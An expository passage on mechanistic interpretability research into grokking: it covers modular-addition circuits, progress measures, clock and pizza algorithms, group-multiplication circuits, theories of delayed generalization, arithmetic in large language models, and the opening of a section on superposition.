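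The MLP has to compute the products for the remaining frequencies. A neuron with input cos(wa) + cos(wb) could produce one by squaring that input, since the square contains 2cos(wa)cos(wb). ReLU instead gives half the input plus half its absolute value, and the absolute value, like a square, rises on both sides of zero. A suitably weighted sum of many such neurons can cancel the unwanted terms.

### Evidence for the algorithm

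The researchers tested each step with a *Fourier transform*, which rewrites a list of 113 numbers as a constant plus cosine and sine waves at frequencies from 1 to 56. They applied it to the embedding, treating each of the 128 coordinates as a list of values for the 113 inputs. The embedding had substantial size at only six frequencies, whereas one without such structure would spread over all 56. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of the six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the *key frequencies*.

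The matrix L has a similarly simple structure. A cosine and a sine at each key frequency give ten waves over the possible answers, and a sum of these reproduces L with an error of less than 0.55 percent of its norm. Each wave comes with a direction in the space of neuron activations, from which L reads how much of the wave to add. If the account is right, the activations along these directions should be cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

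44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb).

The identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the observed coefficients come close to meeting this requirement. For each of the ten directions, a single term of the predicted form explained between 93.2 and 98.2 percent of the variance.

Most individual neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512, a formula with products of at most two waves, all at the same frequency, explained more than 85 percent of the variance. These neurons fall into groups by frequency, and L connects each group almost only to the cosine and sine at its own frequency. The other 79 neurons fit less well.

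A good fit could still miss something that the network needs, so Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with their formulas or removed them:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
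| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the activations | 5.27 |

The rise to 5.27 exceeds the loss of 4.73 from random guessing, but it follows largely from the structure of L, which reads almost nothing outside those ten directions. Replacing the logits is a harder test. The network computes about 1.4 million logits over all pairs and answers, and an approximation with five fitted numbers explained 95 percent of their variance and performed better on the task than the originals. All the improvements are tiny in absolute terms because the network was already almost certain of every answer, but they show that the parts left out of the account contribute nothing useful. Removing any one key frequency from the logits, however, raised the loss significantly.

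This is stronger evidence than researchers have for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, where the proposed components failed a completeness test and no formula predicts their activations. But Nanda wrote in a later review of the work that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand", and that people often overrate the results.

Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights used the same algorithm. Each had a different set of three or four key frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one network and 40, 44 and 53 in another. The algorithm also described two-layer transformers and networks trained with other moduli, though not always as closely. In a network trained on 80 percent of the pairs, the key frequencies explained only 64 percent of the variance in the logits. Researchers have since argued that some networks add by a different algorithm.

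### Restricted and excluded loss

Once they knew the key frequencies of the finished network, Nanda and colleagues could return to earlier checkpoints and measure how much of the algorithm was already in place. They treated each logit as a function of a and b and rewrote it as a sum of products of waves. From this they defined two progress measures:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the terms that make up cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the key frequencies. It is low if the circuit can solve the task without the rest of the network's output.
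- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can still answer the training pairs without the circuit.

Excluded loss relies on the assumption that memorized answers are spread roughly evenly over all frequencies. Memorizing the sum of one pair should not affect the answer to a neighbouring pair, so it produces an isolated spike, which contains every frequency in similar amounts. Removing the five frequencies the circuit uses, out of 56, therefore does little harm to memorized answers but destroys those that come from the circuit.

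A simplified model helps to explain how the two measures can change while accuracy does not. Suppose that memorization raises the right answer's logit by M on training pairs, but raises some wrong answer by M on other pairs. The circuit raises the right answer by G on all pairs. The right answer then leads by G + M on training pairs and by G − M on test pairs:

| M | G | Lead on training pairs | Lead on test pairs | Circuit alone | Memorization alone |
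|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | −2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The circuit grows steadily from the first row to the last, while the answers to the training pairs stay the same. The test answers remain wrong until G exceeds M, then all become correct at once. In the second row, the circuit alone would already answer every test pair correctly, but the memorized part outweighs it.

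### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

The measures divided the training of the main network into three phases, followed by a stable period:

| Epochs | Phase | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorization | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Flat | Flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Low | Drops suddenly | Continues to fall | Levels off |

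In the first phase, the network fits the training pairs without using the key frequencies, so removing them has no effect. During the next 8,000 epochs, training and test loss stay flat and the sum of the squared weights falls smoothly. Excluded loss rises over the same period because the network increasingly depends on the circuit, even for pairs it has memorized.

Test loss drops only during cleanup, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution. The sum of the squared weights then falls sharply, and the weights become concentrated at fewer frequencies. Nanda and colleagues measured this concentration with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when all frequencies have equal size and approaches 1 when a few dominate.

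Restricted loss gives more direct evidence than the agreement in timing, which alone would not prove that leftover memorization keeps the test loss high. It is calculated after removing the leftover memorization at each checkpoint, and it begins to fall before the test loss does. Accuracy with only the key frequencies also improves earlier than ordinary test accuracy. Restricted loss keeps falling after cleanup begins, so the circuit is not yet finished at that point.

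All five networks with the main design finished memorizing around epoch 1,400 and then went through the same phases, but they reached the later ones at different times.

### Why the circuit replaces memorization

Nanda and colleagues suggest that the circuit replaces memorization because it can reach the same training loss with smaller weights. Memorization requires more squared weight as the number of training pairs grows, but the circuit does not. If memorizing each pair took 1 unit of squared weight and the circuit took 3,000, memorizing 20 percent of the pairs, or about 2,550, would take less squared weight than the circuit, but memorizing 30 percent would take more.

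In the experiments, networks trained on 10 or 20 percent of the pairs did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. Those trained on 30 to 50 percent grokked, and those trained on 60 percent or more generalized without a delay. For P = 53, where the full table has only 2,809 pairs, a weight decay of 1 was too weak to cause grokking, but a weight decay of 5 was enough.

The networks Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization, and excluded loss did not rise in the run they plotted without weight decay. This seems to conflict with the million-step run of Power and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues suggest that training instabilities, which other researchers had observed in such runs, can also favour the simpler solution. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) places more emphasis on a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend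 on the overall size of the weights.

The account above does not explain how the circuit gets started. A reader of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* asked why training would strengthen a circuit that is still too weak to be useful, when larger weights carry a penalty. Nanda replied that training probably weakens the memorized part at the same time, as in the simplified model above, where M falls while G rises, but said he had not studied this enough to be confident.

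Nanda and colleagues also trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, giving it new examples at every step. Training and test loss fell together, so there was no grokking, but the loss for individual digits of the answer still dropped suddenly at different times. With only 700 examples, the network first memorized them and generalized later. Limited data therefore explains the delay but not the sudden drops, which Nanda and colleagues suspect come from circuits whose parts are useful only together, as with induction heads.

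### Measures that require the answer first

Restricted and excluded loss can show that a network is making progress long before its accuracy improves, but researchers could define them only after they understood the finished circuit. They had to know that the network uses sine and cosine waves and which frequencies it ends up with. Those frequencies differ from run to run, so no one could have used the original measures to monitor the first run as it happened.

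One variant partly avoids this difficulty by calculating excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, which doesn't require knowing the final key frequencies. The curves look broadly similar. But the choice to look at frequencies still comes from knowing the algorithm, and a network that does a different task would need a different measure. Later work supports the approach for the same task. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) reports results for related measures on networks trained to add, using an analysis fixed before the measures were calculated. The restricted measure showed a gain in all 12 cases and the excluded measure in 11.

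The measures also do not predict when the test loss will drop. In the simplified model, the change comes when G exceeds M, but Nanda and colleagues found no corresponding threshold they could calculate in advance for a real network. Describing the algorithm does not explain why training produces it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that although a network can represent modular addition with waves, training does not have to produce that representation.

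This network has only one layer and solves its task with a single circuit, and Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered it by hand. For larger models, they hoped researchers would automate the analysis, recover at least parts of a mechanism, or find progress measures that do not depend on the task. The local learning coefficient is one such measure, but unlike excluded loss, it cannot show which algorithm the network is coming to rely on.

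## What later grokking studies revised, 2023–2026

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers similar to Nanda and colleagues' to add modulo 59 and concluded that some use a different algorithm. All five networks in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment had learned to add by rotating around circles, which made this look like the natural solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues called that algorithm the *clock*, because it adds angles, and the new one the *pizza*, because it works inside the circle.

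### The clock and the pizza

Both algorithms place the number a on a circle at angle wa. The clock multiplies the coordinates of a and b to get the point at angle w(a+b). The pizza averages the two points:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies between the centre and 2, and so does the midpoint of 0 and 4. The numbers 7 and 9 add up to 16, which is also 4 on the clock, but their midpoint lies between the centre and 8. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. To find the sum, the network has to double the angle, which takes both position 2 and position 8 to 4.

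The MLP can double the angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value. The approximation is loose (0.37 instead of 0.5 at 30 degrees), and trained networks use more neurons. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by listing the MLP's outputs for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the neurons' method as numerical integration. If neurons compute ReLU(cos(t − φ)) for many phases φ spread evenly around the circle, the sum of their outputs, weighted by cos 2φ, approximates an integral proportional to cos 2t.

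The pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)),

while the clock's score has only the second factor. The pizza therefore gives weak scores when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On the clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. With only one of its circles left in place, a pizza network got 32.8 percent of sums right. It needs several circles, so that numbers that are opposite on one are closer together on another.

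Zhong and colleagues used two measures to distinguish the algorithms. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit responds to separate small changes in the embeddings of a and b. A function of the sum of two vectors responds identically to a change in either one, but the product xy changes at rate y when x changes and at rate x when y changes. *Distance irrelevance* is low when the right answer's logit depends mainly on a − b, as expected from the pizza's first factor.

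| | Attention fixed and uniform | Attention learned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

In the network with uniform attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the logits from a single circle, while the clock formula explained 75 percent. When Zhong and colleagues mixed uniform and learned attention in different proportions, networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp threshold as the share of learned attention increased. Wider networks switched at a higher share, perhaps because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention.

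These comparisons cover only networks whose embeddings form clean circles. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, 34 percent of the one-layer transformers qualified, as did between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and they left these networks for later study.

### A disc in both kinds of network

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that "clock" and "pizza" networks use different algorithms. They grouped neurons by frequency and treated the inputs to each group's ReLUs as a cloud of points, one for each pair (a, b). If the attention layer had already added the angles, the points would form a circle. In networks with learned attention, they filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, and two dimensions explained more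 than 99 percent of their variance. The same was true of a "clock" network they had downloaded from Zhong and colleagues.

They explain the disc with a simple model of a first-layer neuron, whose input is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

If φ = ψ for every neuron, the inputs depend only on cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), which are the coordinates of the disc. If the two phases vary independently, the inputs depend on cos(wa), cos(wb), sin(wa) and sin(wb) separately, and the points form a *torus*, the surface of a ring. Networks that received the embeddings of a and b side by side learned the torus, and those that added or averaged them learned the disc. Adding the matching coordinates of the torus gives the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the two shapes as versions of one solution.

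The original network partly fits this view, since its MLP had to compute the products for most of the key frequencies. But the disc describes what enters the MLP, while Zhong and colleagues measured how the whole network responds, and the gradient symmetricity of 33 percent still needs an explanation. There is strong evidence that learned attention does not pass a completed angle sum to the MLP in these networks, but weaker evidence that attention makes no difference to the algorithm.

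McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe what the solutions have in common at a higher level. They compare this shared algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Numbers that share a remainder form a *coset*. A neuron whose frequency does not divide the modulus cannot pick out an exact coset, but it fires on numbers that are close together on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an *approximate coset*. Combining the frequencies narrows the possible answers to one.

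This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If m frequencies are chosen at random for a modulus n, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Four frequencies are enough for a modulus of n = 113, with ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, and six are enough for a modulus ten times as large. McCracken and colleagues note that the transformers Nanda and colleagues analysed used three to eight frequencies. In their own clock, pizza and plain MLP networks, the number grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. However, a description that covers all these networks leaves out the steps where they might differ.

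### Two accounts of combining permutations

Addition modulo 113 is a *group*, a set of elements that can be combined in a way that can be undone. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition. Two teams studied the same small network, with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and disagreed about how it combines rearrangements.

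Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm based on *representations*. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their combination, ab (ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)). The network would look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them in its hidden layer, and score each possible answer c by the *trace* (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

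The 5 × 5 matrix for a rearrangement of five objects has a 1 on its diagonal for each object that stays in place, so its trace is the number of those objects, which is 5 if nothing moves and 3 if two objects swap. The "standard" representation of S₅ uses 4 × 4 matrices that leave out the one direction no rearrangement changes, which lowers the trace by 1. The score for c is therefore the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place, minus 1.

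In the main network, the traces of two representations, standard and sign, explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. The sign representation records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Keeping only these two traces in the logits reduced the loss by 70 percent. The evidence for matrix multiplication in the hidden layer was more mixed. The entries of ρ(ab) accounted for only 11 percent of the variance in the neurons assigned to the standard representation, but removing them raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

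In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) could not find matrix multiplication in their networks, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They found neurons that test statements such as "object 1 ends up in place 5". Suppose the rearrangement y first moves object 1 to place k, and x then moves whatever is in place m to place 5. Object 1 ends up in place 5 only if k = m. A neuron can test this by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtracting k's value from m's. The difference is zero only when k = m.

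ReLU sets negative results to zero, so a second neuron with opposite signs covers the other half of the mismatches. When either neuron fires, object 1 is not in place 5, and the output layer can favour the other rearrangements. Testing all 25 combinations of object and place identifies the answer. The rearrangements that put a given object in a given place form a coset, so Stander and colleagues call this a *coset circuit*. Their networks also used other kinds of cosets.

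The coset circuit makes some unusual predictions, which Stander and colleagues tested on 128 networks:

| Change to the network | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 22.4 |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

Changing the network's nonlinear function to an absolute value after training helps it, though such a change would normally be expected to do damage. It helps because an absolute value lets one neuron detect every mismatch, and the representation account gives no reason to expect this. Stander and colleagues also explain why the logits had looked like traces. Counting the cosets shared by ab and c amounts to counting the objects they put in the same place, so the coset and representation accounts predict similar outputs.

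### Vectors that rearrange one another

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024, revised 2025) that both teams described single neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. The standard representation acts on a four-dimensional space that contains five evenly spaced vectors, and each matrix only shuffles these five. Wu and colleagues call such a set a *ρ-set*. A neuron's input from one rearrangement is the component of one shuffled vector along a fixed direction. Since the vector can land in only five places, the input has at most five values, the pattern Stander and colleagues saw. The input is also a weighted sum of the matrix entries, the pattern Chughtai and colleagues saw.

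The full circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set, 25 in this case. The neuron count explains why networks in the earlier results learned the standard representation more often than another representation that also uses 4 × 4 matrices. That other representation's smallest ρ-set has ten vectors, so its circuit needs 100 neurons.

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each into a *compact proof*, which guarantees a minimum accuracy, ideally in less time than trying every input. A program uses the explanation to build an idealized network, calculates the margin by which its correct answers lead, and checks whether the real network's logits could differ by enough to change any answer. The ρ-set explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking all inputs.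 The coset explanation gave no accuracy guarantee for any network.

The ρ-set explanation also gave no guarantee for about half the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found that many lacked some of the required pairs of vectors or used different directions for different pairs. A failed proof is weaker evidence against an explanation than a successful proof is for it, because the failure may come from how the explanation was translated into a program. The team also repeated the interventions on a network in which the coset account could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction. Even the improvement with absolute values therefore does not distinguish the coset circuit from other explanations.

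Evidence for universality depends on the level of description. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups and distinguished weak universality, in which networks learn circuits from one family, from strong universality, in which they learn the same circuits. They found support only for the weak form. Networks with the same data and architecture but different starting weights learned different representations, in different numbers and in a different order. Researchers later disputed what the family is, and nobody has shown that its members can be predicted from the task alone.

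### Multiplication in another order

The disagreement about S₅ arose partly because one team described neurons in terms of matrix entries and the other in terms of cosets. The choice of description also determined whether researchers found an algorithm or saw noise in networks trained on modular multiplication. Earlier researchers had reported that these networks use all frequencies, without the few sharp peaks found for addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this result to the order in which those researchers had listed the numbers.

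Multiplying powers of the same number means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number from 1 to 6 appears once. The exponents of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7. Exponents wrap around after 5, like the hours on a clock with six positions. The exponent of a number is called its *discrete logarithm*.

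Nguyen trained the same one-layer transformer as Nanda and colleagues to multiply modulo 113, then applied the Fourier transform twice, once with the numbers in their usual order and once in order of their exponents:

| | Usual order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons tuned to one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

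Both columns describe the same weights. A smooth wave over the exponents looks irregular over the ordinary numbers because taking the logarithm reorders the numbers. The task determines this order, whereas an unrestricted search through possible orders might find a spurious pattern. Using a base other than 3 only relabels the frequencies.

The result also shows a limit of the progress measures for addition. Restricted loss is calculated by keeping only a few key frequencies, but this network has none when the numbers are in their usual order. A researcher using that basis could therefore conclude that no circuit was forming. Nguyen found the same kind of structure for ten prime moduli. For modulus 113, it appeared in about 80 percent of runs with different starting weights, and the remaining runs need another explanation. The evidence is spectra and activation patterns, without the ablations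 that support the account of addition, so it shows clearly how the network arranges numbers but less directly how it multiplies them.

### Circuit efficiency and its reversal

These studies revised the account of what networks learn but did not explain why they generalize so late. Nanda and colleagues had suggested that weight decay favours the general circuit because memorization needs larger weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) developed this suggestion into a theory that makes new predictions.

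"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" calls a circuit more *efficient* if it produces larger logits from weights of the same overall size. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by raising the right answers' logits, while weight decay shrinks the weights. A more efficient circuit can produce the same logits with smaller weights, so training strengthens it and weakens less efficient ones. On this account, grokking requires a general circuit that exists alongside a memorizing one, is more efficient, and is slower to learn.

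Varma and colleagues showed in a simulation that these three conditions are enough to produce grokking. They used two fixed lookup tables, one that gives right answers everywhere and one that is right only on the training data, and let training change only the strength of each. With all three conditions in place, test loss fell after a delay. When the general table was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally fast to learn, there was no delay. The simulation assumes that the general circuit is slow to learn, so it can't explain why.

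Because only the memorizing circuit needs more weight as the dataset grows, there should be a *critical dataset size* at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Two predictions follow:

- *Ungrokking*: if a network has already generalized and then trains on a subset well below the critical size, it should go back to memorizing.
- *Semi-grokking*: near the critical size, a network may settle on a mixture of both circuits and reach only middling test accuracy after a delay.

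Varma and colleagues observed both semi-grokking and ungrokking. One semi-grokking network levelled off at a test accuracy of 83 percent. Ungrokking is the more impressive result because the network loses a solution that was still correct for every remaining example. Forgetting usually involves training on something new, but here the researchers only removed examples.

The theory also predicts that the critical size does not depend on the amount of weight decay, as long as there is some. Weight decay should affect how long the change takes. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight settings for arithmetic modulo 97:

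| Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Average time to generalize, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 10 each | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

Between 0.1 and 1.0, more weight decay shortens the delay before generalization, as expected. At the lowest settings, the runs may have ended too soon. The failures at the highest settings fall outside the theory of Varma and colleagues, which assumes that the network can fit its training data.

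### Grokking without competing circuits

Even a linear model, which has no competing circuits, can show delayed generalization. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. Training quickly finds the right w₁, but the training loss doesn't depend on w₂. If w₂ starts at 5 and should be 0, the model makes large errors on test examples where x₂ is not 0. Weight decay that shrinks w₂ by 0.1 percent per step takes about 3,900 steps to reduce it to 0.1, and halving the weight decay doubles that time.

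In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) solves such linear models exactly. Some changes to the weights leave all training predictions the same, and only weight decay drives these changes. The delay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and β the *momentum*, the share of each update carried over to the next. The delays Kim measured on modular addition also followed this scaling. This agreement does not identify the cause, because any process driven by weight decay will tend to run at a speed set by ηλ.

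In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues gave an account of grokking that does not require weight decay. In *lazy* training, the weights move so little that the network keeps its initial features and only combines them differently. In *rich* training, it learns new features. The scale of the output affects which happens. A model that outputs 100(w² − 1) and starts at w = 1 can reach an output of 2 by moving w to about 1.01, while one that outputs w² − 1 has to move w to about 1.73. A network can therefore fit its training data using initial features that do not suit the task, and generalize only after slower changes have given it better ones.

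The lazy-to-rich account explains why large initial weights can cause grokking and why the delay disappears when a network learns useful features from the start. It also covers cases where the overall size of the weights does not fall, which the efficiency account explains poorly. However, the efficiency account explains ungrokking, which a one-way change from lazy to rich training does not by itself predict.

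*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) combines the two accounts by describing how weight decay can itself cause the change from lazy to rich training. Weight decay leaves a small error on the training data after memorization, and this error continues to drive feature learning. The paper tracks these features with the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. On modular addition, the kernel continued to develop Fourier structure after training accuracy had peaked. A grid of 84 × 90 networks with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay showed the predicted delays, and the predicted failures when weight decay was too strong.

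In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) attribute many networks' failure to generalize without weight decay to rounding errors. After a network has memorized its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its logits, without changing its answers. Suppose the right answer's logit is 30 higher than each of the 112 others. The wrong answers then have a combined probability of about 10⁻¹¹. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + 10⁻¹¹ to 1, so the computed loss is exactly zero and the right answer's logit no longer receives a gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*.

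Replacing the softmax with a function that grows more slowly allowed networks to generalize without weight decay. Removing the part of each update that only scales the existing weights had the same effect and also shortened the delay before generalization. Weight decay may therefore help partly by keeping the logits small enough for training to continue. This account explains why training stalls and why networks can grow more confident for a long time before they improve. It explains less about which general solution they eventually find.

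*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) likewise argues that weight decay is unnecessary for delayed generalization, though it can change the delay and determine whether a network reaches a given test accuracy. Power and colleagues' million-step run without weight decay had already suggested in 2022 that it was unnecessary. "Grokking" describes a pair of learning curves that several mechanisms can produce. In the modular addition network, progress measures show a general circuit growing before test accuracy rises, but in Kim's linear models the delay occurs without such a circuit.

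### Addition in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100. They found that these models represent a number on a *helix*, a curve that turns as it climbs. One part of the representation grows with the number, and the others go around circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models were not guaranteed to use circles, since they learned arithmetic from general text.

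These periods suit decimal numbers. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 can give the last digit, since 6 + 9 is 5 modulo 10. The circle with period 100 can locate the answer near 95, but only roughly, because neighbouring numbers on it are 3.6 degrees apart. Combining periods makes up for the weakness of each, as combining frequencies does in the small networks.

Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's activation for a number with a point on the fitted helix, and this preserved much of the activation's effect on the answer. They concluded that the models use a version of the clock, combining the helices for a and b into one for a + b and then reading off the answer. But they could not determine exactly how the MLPs combine the helices, the step that distinguishes the clock from the pizza.

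Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which also examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a Llama 3 model. They traced the answers to a small set of MLP neurons that each follow a simple heuristic. One neuron might fire when the result lies in a certain range, and another when a number has a certain remainder. Each neuron raises the logits of answers that fit its pattern, and the model gets the right answer because that answer's logit is raised the most in total. In Pythia's training checkpoints, these heuristics were already the main source of correct answers early on, with no sign of a later switch to a different algorithm.

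The two descriptions may overlap. A neuron that follows a wave with period 10 and then applies ReLU fires on a few neighbouring last digits, which looks like a heuristic about remainders. A wave with period 100 gives a heuristic about ranges. McCracken and colleagues' approximate cosets connect the two descriptions in the same way for modular addition. The choice between "an algorithm" and "a bag of heuristics" then depends partly on whether one describes single neurons or the pattern across all of them. But the two descriptions also imply different errors. A single clean algorithm should make few errors that depend on the particular numbers, while a collection of heuristics should fail where too few of them apply.

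*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs, which trace influences between learned features, to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The study found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at around 92, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95. The features for "6 plus 9" also contributed when the model predicted numbers in settings where the text does not present an addition problem, such as the year in a list of journal citations.

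When asked how it had found the answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of adding the ones and carrying. It had presumably learned this explanation from text, separately from the ability to add. The model's two paths resemble the components of the helix, one of which represents size while the others represent remainders. The findings about the paths and the helix come from different methods applied to different models, so the similarity does not establish that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a helix.

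### Delayed generalization in pretraining

Most grokking experiments train a small network on the same examples thousands of times. Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorize everything first. They also learn many tasks at once, so a sudden improvement on one can be hard to detect in the average loss.

In *Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model trained in a single pass over its data. They report that benchmark performance kept improving after the loss on particular groups of training examples had levelled off. The loss levelled off at different times for different groups, so the model as a whole had no single moment of grokking.

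OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model: in each layer, it sends every token to a few of many small MLPs. Li and colleagues used the sequence of chosen MLPs, or route, as a progress measure. Over training, different examples came to follow more similar routes, even on data whose loss no longer changed, and the similarity tracked improvement on the benchmarks. The measure needs neither test data nor a known circuit. But routes can become more similar for reasons other than generalization, and benchmark questions, unlike the missing entries of an addition table, are not held-out examples of the training task. The study therefore shows that a model can keep improving after the loss on some of its data has settled, but not that a general circuit has replaced memorized answers.

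In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on invented facts, which gave them more control. The models had to combine two facts, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born. They learned to do this only long after fitting the training data, and how quickly they learned depended on the ratio of combined to single facts rather than on the total amount of data. This complicates the idea of a critical dataset size for tasks of this kind.

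Even after grokking, the models failed to combine facts that they had seen only individually in training. Wang and colleagues found that the lower layers looked up the first fact and the upper layers looked up the second. Because these facts never appeared as a second step in training, the upper layers had not stored them and the circuit could not retrieve them there. On a different task, comparing two people's ages, the models did generalize to such facts because they could look up both ages in parallel in the same layers.

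## Superposition and circuits built from learned features, 2022–2026

Nanda and colleagues could describe the modular addition network neuron by neuron because most of its neurons work at a single frequency. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic. Olah and colleagues attributed such neurons to superposition in 2020 but had no theory of when superposition would help a network. Researchers developed one in 2022, then tried to separate the mixed features and trace circuits between them.

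### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of n features into m numbers and then recover the list, with m smaller than n. Each feature xᵢ is 0 with probability S, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx,
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is Wᵢ, the direction that represents feature i in the compressed vector h. To recover the feature, the network takes the dot product of h with the same direction, adds a constant bᵢ (the *bias*) and applies ReLU. The loss for one input is

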